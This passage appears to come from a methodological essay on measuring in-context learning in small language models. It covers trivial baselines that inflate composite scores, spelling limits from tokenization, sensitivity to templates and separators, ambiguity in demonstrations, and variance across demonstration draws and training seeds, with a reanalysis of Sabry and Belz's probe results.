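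The same habit has a large effect on the composite. The rule "always give the first item" scores 100% on two tasks, 33.3% on two and 20% on two, so its composite is

(2 × 100 + 2 × 33.3 + 2 × 20) / 19 = 16.1%

This is higher than the composites of all three copy-trained models, which range from 14.7% to 15.2%. A one-line program that doesn't use the demonstrations would therefore rank second in this comparison, after the natural-text model. The six tasks on which this rule scores above zero supply 49% of the natural-text model's total score.

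### Where the gap between the models comes from

The natural-text model leads the forward-copy model by 4.8 points on average, and five tasks account for 81% of that lead: "capitalize", "first of three", "capitalize first letter", "first of five" and "lowercase first letter". On the other fourteen tasks, the natural-text model averages 10.3% and the forward-copy model 9.0%. The forward-copy model is slightly ahead on seven of those fourteen, though some of these differences are no larger than the spread across seeds. The median task score, which a few very high scores cannot pull up, is 12.8% for the natural-text model and 10.9% for the forward-copy model.

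If the letter-case data are what they appear to be, each of the five tasks requires the model to reproduce the beginning of the query, either the first word of a list or the first letter or letters of a word, sometimes with a change of case. So the composite mostly shows that the natural-text model is better at this one kind of operation, which is a much narrower finding than being better at in-context learning. The difference is still real, and it is not limited to copying from lists, since the natural-text model leads by 14.8% to 11.0% even without the six tasks on which the first-item rule earns marks.

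The same five tasks also account for most of the composite's growth with model size. They contribute 76% of the increase between the natural-text models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights, while "last of three" rises only from 3.2% to 4.4% and "word length" falls from 13.3% to 12.8%.

The smallest natural-text model, with 0.13 billion weights, has a composite score of 5.3%. Six tasks whose answers are probably a single letter or a number, and so relatively easy to guess, supply 46% of that score. The same tasks supply 24% of the largest model's score. The composite therefore measures somewhat different things in the two models, and a doubling of the score does not mean that a model has become twice as good at anything in particular.

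With nineteen tasks and twelve models, a reader needs a summary. A more informative one than the average over all tasks would group similar tasks, give each group's average next to its floor, and leave out tasks on which no model beats the floor.

### When a probe becomes a spelling test

Another reason for low scores at the bottom of the table is that several tasks there depend on spelling, but the model receives a common word like "clean" as a single identifying number instead of as letters. To answer "N" for the last letter of "clean", the model must have learned during training that the word ends in "n", perhaps from texts that spell words out or break them up in unusual ways.

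As Sabry and Belz's natural-text models grow from 0.13 to 1 billion weights, they improve much more on tasks about first letters than on one about last letters. Scores rise from 10.1% to 28.6% on "capitalize first letter" and from 5.5% to 28.5% on "lowercase first letter", but on "capitalize last letter" they go from 4.8% to 9.6% and then fall to 8.3%. All twelve of Sabry and Belz's models score between 4.8% and 9.6% on that last task, which is probably no better than always naming a common final letter. On "next capital letter", they score between 2.4% and 4.9%, and guessing a random letter would score 3.8%.

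Other research has found that models spell the beginnings of tokens most accurately. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) tested whether models could write out the letters of a single token after seeing a few examples. Every model got the first letter right more than 94% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later position but was still above 70% at the fifth letter. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94.4% of its tokens without any mistake, but Amber, with 6.7 billion weights, spelled only 58.9% correctly. Since a model of that size misspells about four tokens in ten, one with a billion weights or fewer is unlikely to spell the ends of most words correctly.

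Knowing which letters a word contains is also easier than knowing where they are. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) asked seven models questions about strings of four to ten characters. On average, the models correctly counted how often a given letter appeared 77.3% of the time. They correctly gave the position of its first appearance 43.6% of the time, and of its last 32.4%. GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 89.5%, 64.7% and 63.1% on these three tasks. All seven models are from the GPT-4o generation or earlier and are well behind current ones, but they are far larger than the models of Sabry and Belz.

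The models often failed these questions even though the wording stated the task plainly and they did not have to infer a rule from examples. A low score on a last-letter probe is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot learn from demonstrations.

How much of this the tokenizer causes depends on the task. On the two position tasks, Uzan and Pinter found that GPT-4o did worse when the letter was inside a longer token, with correlations of −0.25 and −0.26. No other property they examined was as strongly related to its accuracy, and the number of tokens in the word made almost no difference. On the counting tasks, how the tokenizer split the word mattered less than the word's length and the size of the right answer. Word-length probes probably involve both problems, since the model has to know the letters and count them. In Sabry and Belz's models, "word length" shows no clear improvement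 with model size. All twelve scores lie between 9.9% and 14.7%, about what one would expect from models that give a plausible number without counting.

Giving a model information about the letters in each token helps with some spelling tasks but not others. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) describes models whose internal representation of each token includes information about its characters and their order. These models were 14.8 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary model at counting letters and 5.9 points more accurate on tasks about a letter's position. Both kinds of model scored 0% at reversing a word, usually because they wrote it forward. Knowing the letters was not enough for this task, since the models also lacked a way to rearrange them.

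Testers can avoid much of this trouble by checking spelling knowledge separately. If a model cannot name the last letter of "clean" when asked directly, its failure to infer "give the last letter" from ten demonstrations is uninformative about in-context learning. The same check works for weekdays, capitals and translations. It would also show which low scores come from missing knowledge, so that testers can exclude them from an average meant to measure in-context learning.

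## Why keep the prompt format and the number of examples fixed?

A template contains no information about the rule, but the model still uses every token of it to compute an answer. Changing "Q:" to "Input:", or a blank line to a semicolon, can therefore change the score even when the inputs, outputs and rule stay the same. The number of demonstrations also matters, and with very few of them the prompt may not determine the rule at all. Testers usually deal with both problems by using the same template and number of demonstrations for every model, as Sabry and Belz did with all twelve of theirs.

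### How separators and labels affect the answer

A template has to show where each input, output and demonstration ends. If a tester separated them only with commas, the first two demonstrations of the specimen prompt would read "river, plum, chair, river, lamp, tiger, cloud, lamp", which looks like a single list of eight words. The words and their order would be the same, but the model would have to infer the input-output pairs from which words repeat.

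Most separators are less confusing than that, but they can still make a large difference. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between examples, trying 30 characters that included commas, hash signs and line breaks. On the dictionary lookup task from Chen and colleagues, in which the model must find the entry for a given key, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored anywhere from 0% to 95%, depending on the separator. The model's attention to the right key was 25% stronger with a line break than with a space, so the separator seems to affect whether the model finds the relevant part of the prompt.

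Labels such as "Q:" and "Input:" may matter because of what usually follows them in training text. Many web pages use "Q:" and "A:" for questions and answers in full sentences, while "Input" and "Output" are common in programming exercises. A space after the last colon can also matter, because it can change the first token of a correct answer.

### How large the effect is

Researchers noticed this problem soon after GPT-3. According to Su and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues found in 2021 that small changes to a prompt could shift performance by up to 30%, and in 2023 Sclar and colleagues reported differences of up to 76 points between formats. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a larger study by Mizrahi and colleagues, covering 20 models and 39 tasks, in which rewording the instructions changed which models performed best. These studies tested models that are now old.

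Su and colleagues tested somewhat newer models. On MMLU, scores with the best and worst separators differed by 16 to 29 points for four open models with 7 to 70 billion weights, and by 46 points for GPT-4o. By choosing the separator, they could put any of the three smaller models in first place. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the gaps for the open models were only 2 to 10 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test.

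A gap between the best and worst of 30 separators can come mostly from one bad result. Across the 30, GPT-4o averaged 69.3% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. Its best score, 78.6% with "@", was about one standard deviation above the average, but its worst, 33.0% with "?", was about four below. A randomly chosen separator would usually have scored much closer to the average than the 46-point gap suggests.

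In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to sort messages from bank customers into categories with arbitrary names such as "class_01", whose meanings it could learn only from the prompt. It scored between 20% and 80%, depending on whether a space or a line break separated the examples, and increasing the number of demonstrations from two to ten did not remove this sensitivity. This test is probably better evidence about function-style probes than the MMLU results, because its demonstrations show what the answers mean as well as what they should look like.

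Newer models seem less sensitive to formatting, at least in some respects. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open models on six multiple-choice tests. They added spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at the beginning and end of the prompt and recorded the largest drop in accuracy. This drop averaged 0.8 points for GPT-5 and 1.9 points for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 5.4 to 21.6 points for the open models. Larger models were not reliably less sensitive. The drop was 7.2 points for a Qwen model with 4 billion weights, 16.5 for one with 8 billion and 5.4 for one with 32 billion.

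Romanou and colleagues conclude that the commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. This holds for typos and other changes to individual words, which lowered GPT-5's score by up to 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by up to 6.5. But the commercial models did clearly better when spaces and line breaks were added, which is much more like changing the template than adding typos is, because typos damage the question itself. The prompts contained no demonstrations, so this result doesn't cover the separators between demonstrations. It is also weak evidence about models with a billion weights or fewer that have only been trained to predict text.

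### How much of the effect comes from scoring

A model can also lose points by giving the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't accept. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) put the same questions to four models in five formats. One format required JSON, a notation for structured data, with no other markup. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, still began 85% of its answers with the marks that open a code block. The program could read only 2.8% of its answers, and the model scored 0.7%. Averaged over seven tests, the gap between Phi-4's best and worst formats was 76 points. The gap was 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B, whose answers the program could nearly always read.

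In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt format comes from scoring. They tested seven models with twelve templates, first with standard automatic scoring and then with another language model judging whether each answer was right. On ARC-Challenge, switching to the language model judge reduced the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates from 28 points to half a point. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave equally stable rankings without a language model judge.

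Their results show that templates still change individual answers. Human annotators checked the answers given under all twelve templates to 50 questions from each of six tests. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, this was true of only 52%. The average score can stay almost the same if a new template corrects about as many answers as it makes wrong.

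The scoring method can change which of two models looks better. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. When the tester compared the probabilities of the options, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. When the models had to write out an answer, Gemma-4 fell to 45.7% and Qwen3.6 rose to 85.9%.

Using a language model as a judge would help less with function-style probes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that testers more often use probabilities for models that have only been pretrained, because these models lack the question-and-answer format that exact matching requires.

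A judge also has little to interpret in a one-word answer. Strict scoring can still exaggerate a template's effect, because a model that produces a quotation mark or line break before the right word scores zero under HITS@1. A tester can check for this by letting the model generate a few more tokens.

### Twenty templates on GPT-J

To study function vectors, Todd and colleagues tested their own suite with twenty other templates. These included `Input: … Output: …`, `x: … f(x): …`, one with only an arrow between input and output, and one in which "A:" marks the input instead of the answer. They ran GPT-J on six tasks, either with shuffled answers in the demonstrations or with no demonstrations, and repeated both tests after adding a function vector to the model's internal activity.

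| Accuracy of GPT-J (%) | Default template | Twenty other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled answers | 39.1 ± 1.2 | 32.3 ± 12.8 |
| No demonstrations | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 6.2 ± 4.3 |
| Shuffled answers, function vector added | 90.8 ± 0.9 | 76.2 ± 13.8 |
| No demonstrations, function vector added | 57.5 ± 1.7 | 40.0 ± 16.7 |

The two columns probably use ± for different things. For the default template, it is the standard deviation over five random seeds. For the twenty others, it is most likely the spread between templates, though Todd and colleagues mention only "higher variance" and don't specify what the figure covers. If it also included differences between tasks, it would probably be larger, because with the default template and a function vector, accuracy without demonstrations ranged from 19.7% to 83.2% across the six tasks, a standard deviation of about 20 points.

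On that reading, the default template's 39.1% is only about half a standard deviation above the average of the others, and some of the twenty probably did better. The template also affected the score much more than the seed did. If a tester used a single template and reported ± 1.2, that figure would be accurate for that template but very misleading about how well the model does the task in general.

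The comparison somewhat favors the default template. Todd and colleagues kept only queries that GPT-J got right with ten correct demonstrations, presumably in the default format, and they extracted the function vectors from prompts in that format. More importantly, they didn't report results for the twenty templates with correct demonstrations, which testers normally use. Correct demonstrations might make the template matter less, because they give the model more information about the task.

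### Comparing models on one template

Using the same template for every model removes some of the effect of formatting from a comparison, but not all of it. The score of model m with template t can be split into three parts:

score(m, t) = a(m) + b(t) + c(m, t)

Here a(m) is the model's average over all templates, b(t) is how much easier or harder the template is for models in general, and c(m, t) is how well this template suits this model in particular. If models A and B use the same template, the difference between their scores is

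a(A) − a(B) + c(A, t) − c(B, t)

The template's general effect, b(t), cancels out because both models use the same template. If they used different ones, the comparison could be badly wrong. The last two terms remain, though, so one model can still score higher because the template suits it better.

These terms can be large enough to reverse a ranking. Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompts altered the ranking of their six open models in 63% of cases. Rankings were more stable with demonstrations than without, but even the mildest changes altered them in about half of the tests. Voronov and colleagues found in 2024 that no format was consistently best for all models, as Hua and colleagues recount.

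Familiarity with the prompt format can affect comparisons between models trained on different text, such as those of Sabry and Belz. Their natural-text models were trained on more ordinary writing than the models trained with copying snippets, and so probably on more pages that use labels like "Q:" and "A:". Part of the largest natural-text model's 4.8-point lead over the forward-copy model could come from this familiarity. A test with a single template can't show how large that part is.

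### Using several templates

One solution is to test every model with several templates and report the average and the spread. If the templates are a fair sample, averaging over T templates reduces the typical size of the c terms by a factor of about √T. With twelve templates, an effect of 3 points would shrink to about 0.9. Hua and colleagues found that twelve templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than a hundred, so a moderate number may be enough.

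The main drawback of varying the prompt template is the extra computation. Twelve models, nineteen tasks and three draws of demonstrations require 684 runs with one template and 8,208 with twelve. For small models with one-token answers, even the larger number takes little computation compared with training the models. The burden is much greater when testing a large commercial model or every checkpoint of a training run. A reasonable compromise is to use one template for most of the work and repeat the most important comparisons with other templates.

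The choice of templates also affects the result. An average over thirty separators includes some that hardly anyone would use, such as a question mark between examples. Mehta recommends reporting the range from the worst format to the best, but this range can only grow as testers add formats, so a range over five is not comparable with a range over thirty. A standard deviation is easier to compare. Testers should also choose the templates before seeing the results. If they pick the best template for each model using the same queries they report scores on, some of the apparent improvement will be luck.

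### Why one demonstration is not enough

The first demonstration in the sample prompt fits both an alphabetical rule and a rule about position. The same is true of any single demonstration in the alphabetical tasks, because a rule that picks whatever is in the correct word's position gives the same answer.

Further demonstrations exclude the positional rule unless the answer happens to be in the same place every time. In a randomly ordered list of three words, the answer is equally likely to be in each position. The probability that k demonstrations all fit a single position is therefore

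3 × (1/3)ᵏ

The probability that a prompt is ambiguous is 1 with one demonstration, 1/3 with two, 1/9 with three and about 1 in 20,000 with ten.

The ambiguity limits the score that even a perfect learner could get. Imagine a program that considers only the alphabetical rule and the three positional rules, and picks at random among those that fit the demonstrations. When two rules fit, it picks the right one half the time, and the wrong one still gives the right word in a third of cases, so it scores 2/3 on ambiguous prompts. Its overall expected score is

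1 − (1/3)ᵏ

or 66.7% with one demonstration, 96.3% with three and 99.998% with ten. A score of 65% would be close to the best possible for this program in a 1-shot test, but poor in a 10-shot test. A language model has many more rules to choose from, such as "give the shortest word", so it may need more demonstrations than this calculation suggests.

Ten demonstrations is a sensible default for larger models. Todd and colleagues found that the accuracy of GPT-J and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally rose with more demonstrations but leveled off on many tasks after a few. Sabry and Belz tested only one and ten, so it is unclear whether their small models would have kept improving beyond ten.

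### From ten demonstrations to one

Sabry and Belz's largest natural-text model had a composite score of 20.0% with ten demonstrations and 9.8% with one. The table shows the 10-shot score followed by the 1-shot score for all twelve models.

| Training text | 0.13 billion weights | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 5.3 → 4.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 20.0 → 9.8 |
| Forward copy | 4.1 → 3.9 | 7.8 → 4.8 | 15.2 → 7.9 |
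| Backward copy | 3.8 → 3.1 | 8.4 → 4.5 | 14.7 → 6.0 |
| Mixed copy | 5.2 → 4.2 | 10.4 → 4.7 | 14.9 → 8.0 |

The number of examples changes how much model size appears to matter. With ten examples, the natural-text model with 0.5 billion weights scores nearly twice as high as the one with 0.13 billion, but with one example they score the same. On standard benchmarks, by contrast, going from three examples to one made almost no difference. The largest natural-text model scored 24.2% with three and 24.3% with one.

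Ambiguity explains little of the drop in accuracy from ten demonstrations to one. The largest natural-text model's accuracy fell most on "capitalize", from 54.8% to 4.4%, even though a single pair like "without → Without" makes that rule fairly clear. On "alphabetically first of three", where one demonstration is always ambiguous, its accuracy fell only from 19.7% to 13.2%. Copying the first word explains the 13.2% about as well as it explained the score with ten demonstrations. The model scored 37.0% on "first of three", and the first word is also alphabetically first about a third of the time, so copying it would give about 12.3%. The additional demonstrations seem to help this model mainly by repeating a pattern, and less by excluding other rules.

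Sabry and Belz write that the ranking of the four kinds of training text stays stable when the number of demonstrations changes. This is true of first place among the largest models, where natural text leads in both tests. But at 0.5 billion weights, the natural-text model drops from second place to last, and the forward-copy model rises from last to first.

The new order may not mean much, because the four 1-shot scores are within 0.7 points of one another. Sabry and Belz give a ± of about 0.8 for each score, but this is the average of the standard deviations on the individual tasks, which they describe as a rough stand-in for the composite's uncertainty. If the errors on different tasks are independent, they largely cancel out, so the composite's standard deviation is only about 0.2 and a 0.7-point gap would be fairly convincing. If the errors rise and fall together, the standard deviation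 is about 0.8 and the gap would be negligible.

Even a reliable gap of this size would be weak evidence about in-context learning. About four-fifths of the forward-copy model's lead over the natural-text model comes from four tasks ("capitalize", "capitalize first letter", "next item" and "previous item"), and neither model scores above 6% on any of them. More than half of the natural-text model's score comes from the six easily guessed letter and number tasks. With one demonstration, models of this size do so poorly that the test can hardly distinguish between them.

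## Why average over several draws of examples, and how many are enough?

Two testers can use the same model, rule, template and number of demonstrations and still get different scores, because their programs drew different demonstrations or put them in a different order. Some draws show the rule clearly, while others leave it ambiguous or contain the answer to the query. Averaging over several draws keeps the score from depending on one lucky or unlucky prompt. The number of draws needed depends mainly on whether each draw is used for a single query or for all of them.

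### How much the draw matters

In the best-known early result, from *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao and colleagues (2021) gave a version of GPT-3 four movie reviews labeled positive or negative and had it label new ones. Changing only the order of the four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%, close to the best systems of the time. One cause was recency bias, a tendency to repeat labels from near the end of the prompt. Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, found similar gaps in models of several sizes, and an order that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. Their method for choosing good orders raised accuracy by a relative 13% on average across eleven text classification tasks.

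Order seems to matter less on simple tasks when the prompt has many demonstrations. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026), accuracy hardly changed across five random orders of the same demonstrations on classification tasks, but was unstable on reasoning tasks, where each demonstration includes worked steps. In the classification and regression tasks of *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026), the standard deviation across orders was only about 11% of the average loss. Function-style probes have one-word answers and no worked steps, so a 10-shot probe is probably closer to the classification tasks.

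But a stable average can hide large changes in single prompts. According to *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), reordering twelve demonstrations left the average margin for the right answer unchanged, but the margin moved by more than one nat on half of the prompts, changing the odds by a factor of more than 2.7. The attention heads that read the demonstrations favored the later ones, and 24 other heads counteracted this. Switching off those 24 heads made the model favor whichever label came last.

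The choice of demonstrations can matter more than the rule itself. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) uses a task of inferring a concept from positive and negative examples, and calculates how many examples it takes to rule out every other concept. Differences between concepts accounted for only 4–28% of the variance in that number, and the rest came from which examples the program happened to draw.

### How a prompt combines its demonstrations

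The function vectors that Todd and colleagues studied can be broken down into contributions from single demonstrations. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, a paper at the ICML machine learning conference, worked mainly with Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model. They first blocked attention so that the last token of the prompt could draw only on the query and one demonstration, and recorded the resulting vector vᵢ. After doing this for each demonstration, they fitted the vector of the full prompt as a weighted sum:

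v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Each position in the prompt had one weight, which was the same for a whole batch of prompts. The average cosine similarity between the predicted and actual vectors was at least 0.925 (1 means the same direction), and the weighted sum explained at least 87.5% of the variation. Adding the predicted vector to the model's activity on a prompt without demonstrations restored most of the accuracy that adding the actual vector did.

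If this account is right, a prompt with many demonstrations already does some averaging of its own. Suppose that each vᵢ is the true task signal plus independent noise with standard deviation s, and that the weights add up to one. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of

s × √(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²)

With equal weights, this is 0.58s for three demonstrations and 0.32s for ten, so an unusual example should do less harm in a 10-shot prompt than in a 3-shot one.

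The model doesn't weight all demonstrations equally, though. In ordinary prompts, later demonstrations received more attention. Wang and colleagues also built prompts in which about two thirds of the demonstrations were ambiguous. For example, "put → put" fits both "give the past tense" and "repeat the word", while "sing → sang" fits only the first. The heads that produce the function vector attended more to the unambiguous pairs. In one past-tense task with ten demonstrations, the three unambiguous ones received 61% of the attention in the intact model, but 32% when the researchers blocked information from passing between demonstrations.

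This shift in attention helps the model ignore unhelpful examples, but it also makes the result depend on fewer examples. If the attention shares were the weights in the sum, ten examples with 61% of the attention on three of them would average out noise about as well as seven equally weighted examples. If a draw contains no clear example, the model has none to shift its attention to. However, the evidence is about the signal inside certain heads, and later layers may not turn that signal into answers so simply.

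### Ambiguous and identifying demonstrations

In October 2026, Tong, Zeng and Zhang measured the effect on accuracy in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*. They tested two Qwen models on two tasks, matching countries with sports and companies with people such as their founders. For each task, they made one pool of ten pairs that fit several plausible rules and another of ten pairs that identify the intended rule more clearly. They kept the template and test queries the same. The table shows accuracy with ambiguous demonstrations, then with identifying ones.

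| Task and model | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports, 235 billion weights | 26.5 → 42.1 | 26.7 → 54.2 | 20.2 → 60.2 |
| Sports, 30 billion weights | 12.2 → 17.6 | 15.1 → 41.0 | 16.4 → 55.9 |
| People, 235 billion weights | 71.3 → 94.0 | 70.8 → 93.1 | 64.8 → 84.5 |
| People, 30 billion weights | 73.5 → 90.8 | 77.5 → 95.0 | 82.0 → 99.0 |

Identifying demonstrations worked better than ambiguous ones in all twelve comparisons. On the sports task, two identifying demonstrations helped each model more than eight ambiguous ones. The gap grew with more demonstrations only on the sports task, although Tong and colleagues write that it generally grows. On the people task, it stayed about the same for the smaller model and shrank slightly for the larger one. The pools are also very small. Any two sets of eight pairs from a pool of ten share at least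 six, so the results depend heavily on which pairs the researchers chose for the pool.

The second experiment controls the amount of evidence exactly. The program picks two numbers, adds, subtracts or multiplies them, and keeps the remainder after division by 17. The demonstration (0, 0) → 0 fits all three rules, while most other pairs of numbers give a different answer under each rule. An ideal predictor, which is given the three possible rules and updates their probabilities correctly, was given eight demonstrations, of which on average a quarter fit only one rule. It still assigned an average of 7.5% of the probability to the two wrong rules.

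Nearly all of this error comes from unlucky draws. The probability that none of the eight demonstrations is identifying is 0.75⁸, or 10%. The ideal predictor can then only guess, which puts two thirds of the probability on wrong rules, so these prompts contribute 10% × 2/3 = 6.7 of the 7.5 points. It is almost perfect on the other nine prompts out of ten, but the average error doesn't show this split. Small transformers trained on the same problem did much worse, with an average error of 45% when a quarter of the demonstrations were identifying and 6% when all of them were.

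### Sources of variation and what reduces them

The draw of demonstrations is only one of several accidents that affect a score. The model might have come out differently with another training seed. The tester could have used another template, other queries or other tasks. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses a formula that divides each source of variance by the number of times the tester repeats it. A version for a suite of probes, in which each demonstration set serves all queries of its task, is

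Var(composite) ≈ A/R + B/T + C/K + D/(K·S) + Q/(K·N) + E/(K·S·N)

| Term | Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| A/R | training seed | more training runs (R) |
| B/T | template | more templates (T) |
| C/K | choice of tasks | more tasks (K) |
| D/(K·S) | demonstration seed | more demonstration sets per task (S), or more tasks |
| Q/(K·N) | choice of queries | more queries per task (N), or more tasks |
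| E/(K·S·N) | the rest, such as a set that helps with some queries and not others | more of any of these three |

The first two terms stand for training and template effects that raise or lower scores on all tasks together, so adding tasks doesn't reduce them. The third term matters only if the suite is meant to represent a wider class of tasks, and is zero if only these nineteen are of interest.

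More queries reduce only the last two terms. If a tester runs 10,000 queries with one template and one model, the standard error computed from the queries alone will be very small, but the score may still be far off. Messing showed this with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. As the number of votes grew, the usual 95% intervals contained the true value less often, because the intervals shrank while the error from prompts and automated judges did not.

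The largest source of variance differs from test to test. For current models on MMLU, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance to differences between questions and under 3% to the prompt. Accuracy across four prompt variants ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%.

Scores can vary far more between training runs than between repeated tests of one model. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports three training runs of one method that scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on the same mathematics test. Changing the training seed produced about fifty times as much variation as repeatedly sampling answers from one finished model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the variation between runs was about twice the error from drawing 1,000 test items. Both papers study further training of existing models, so the figures may not apply to models trained from scratch. But they show that one model's score,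 even with a small error bar, can be a poor estimate of how well its training method usually performs.

### One set for all queries, or a new set for each

A tester can draw one set of demonstrations and use it for every query, or draw a new set for each query. If the set is shared, an unusually helpful or misleading draw affects every answer, however many queries there are. Drawing new sets lets these effects cancel out as the number of queries grows.

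Take a task on which a model averages 20%, and suppose that demonstration sets differ in quality with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The variance of one right-or-wrong answer is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, of which the quality of the set accounts for 0.05² = 0.0025. For N queries, the variance of the score is

shared set: 0.0025 + (0.16 − 0.0025)/N

new set for each query: 0.16/N

The table gives the standard errors, which are the square roots of these variances, in percentage points.

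| Queries | One shared set | New set for each query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

When all queries share one set of examples, going from 1,000 to 10,000 queries is almost useless. Queries that share a set form what statisticians call a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction for clustered questions, such as several about the same passage of text, because the ordinary formula treats them as independent and underestimates the error. The same correction applies here, but it requires several clusters, and a tester with one shared set has only one.

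Using several shared sets has the advantage of showing how much scores differ between sets. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, drew ten fixed sets for each task, ran every query with all ten, and reported the mean and standard deviation across sets. Their standard deviation also includes some noise from the model's answers, because they randomly sampled one answer per prompt.

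Drawing a new demonstration set for each query hides how much accuracy depends on the set. Tong and colleagues drew new demonstrations for every prompt and repeated the experiment with five seeds. Each seed covered 100 prompts divided among three shot counts, or about 33 per count. At an accuracy of 42.1%, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 8.6 points, and the reported figure is 8.0. At 26.5%, chance would give 7.6, and the reported figure is 7.3. These deviations reflect the small number of prompts and provide almost no information about differences between demonstration sets.

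### How many draws are enough

With shared sets, each set gives one score, and the number of sets determines how precisely the tester knows their mean. A 95% confidence interval for the mean of S scores with standard deviation s is

mean ± t × s/√S

where t depends on S. It is much larger than the familiar 1.96 when S is small, because a few scores also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

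| Demonstration sets | t | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ± 2.5 s |
| 5 | 2.78 | ± 1.2 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | ± 0.7 s |
| 20 | 2.09 | ± 0.5 s |

If three sets give a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval runs from about 15% to 25%, so readers who mistake "20 ± 2" for the interval will be far too confident. The standard deviation is also very uncertain with three scores, and its true value could plausibly be half as large or six times as large. Three sets are enough to catch a freak result, but ten is a more reasonable minimum for a published comparison. Doubling the number to twenty narrows the interval by only about a third.

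When each query gets its own draw of examples, the number of seeds matters much less than the total number of prompts. At 20% accuracy, 100 queries give a standard error of √(0.16/100), or 4 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point takes 1,600 different queries, and running them all with one seed works as well as dividing them among several. Running the same 100 queries with sixteen seeds helps less, because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of queries.

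Some tasks don't have 1,600 queries. There are only seven weekdays, and the country-capital task has 197 pairs. If the tester runs all of them and only wants to know how well the model does on those items, the choice of queries adds no error. The tester can then improve the estimate only by varying the demonstrations and templates. Messing found something similar with a pool of 200 MMLU questions. The standard method's error stopped falling once the tester had used every question, while averaging over several prompt variants eventually cut the error to about half.

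Repeated runs can agree closely even when a score is imprecise. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test for models that process images and text, includes three runs of one model on the same items with different seeds. The standard deviation was under 0.5 points on every task, but according to the paper, it should not be used to decide whether two models differ, because it leaves out the largest source of error, the choice of items.

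### What the error bars of Sabry and Belz cover

Sabry and Belz report a composite of 20.0 ± 1.3 for their largest natural-text model. Like the ± on their 1-shot scores, the 1.3 is an average of the standard deviations on the nineteen tasks. If the tasks vary independently, the composite's standard deviation is

√(s₁² + s₂² + … + s₁₉²) / 19

which comes to about 0.3 with the published values.

Their own trials at 0.13 billion weights suggest that this formula is roughly accurate. In the trials that set the dose of copying snippets, they calculated the composite's standard deviation directly from each seed's composite. For the natural-text model on five standard benchmarks, it was 0.89, compared with 0.95 from the formula for independent tasks and 1.34 from averaging the five standard deviations. Most of the variation came from one benchmark, though, so this is a fairly weak check.

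Sabry and Belz are less clear about what the three seeds are. Their description of the probes refers to demonstration seeds, but they also average perplexity over three seeds, on a fixed set of texts with no demonstrations. A single trained model would get the same perplexity every time, so those are presumably training seeds.

The size of the standard deviations suggests that the probe results come from a single trained model for each condition. In the trials, which used six seeds, the natural-text model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, had a standard deviation of 4.6 points. In the main results, it was 0.5 for the same model size and kind of text. Using five demonstrations in the trials instead of three is unlikely to explain a ninefold difference. It would be well explained if the trials used six separately trained models and the main results used one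 model with three demonstration seeds. The largest natural-text model's MMLU score also has a standard deviation of 0.0, which would be surprising for three separate training runs.

The deviations on the probes are also small. Pooled over the nineteen tasks, they are about as large as chance would produce with 650 independent prompts per task. This suggests that Sabry and Belz drew new demonstrations for each query, or that the sets of demonstrations hardly differed in quality.

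The draw of demonstrations can't explain the natural-text model's 4.8-point lead over the forward-copy model. With three seeds each, the 95% interval for the lead is about ± 0.7 points using the smaller standard deviations and about ± 2.7 points using the averaged ones of 1.3 and 1.1, so both intervals exclude zero.

The larger question is whether new training runs would give the same result. The three copy-trained models allow a rough check, because they amount to three runs of the same experiment if the direction of copying makes no difference. Their composites have a standard deviation of 0.7 points at 0.13 billion weights, 1.4 at 0.5 billion and 0.3 at 1 billion. The largest natural-text model is 5.1 points above their average, so its lead is probably not due to chance variation between training runs. At 0.5 billion weights, the natural-text model falls within the range of the other three,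 so there is no good evidence of a difference.

### Comparing models on the same prompts

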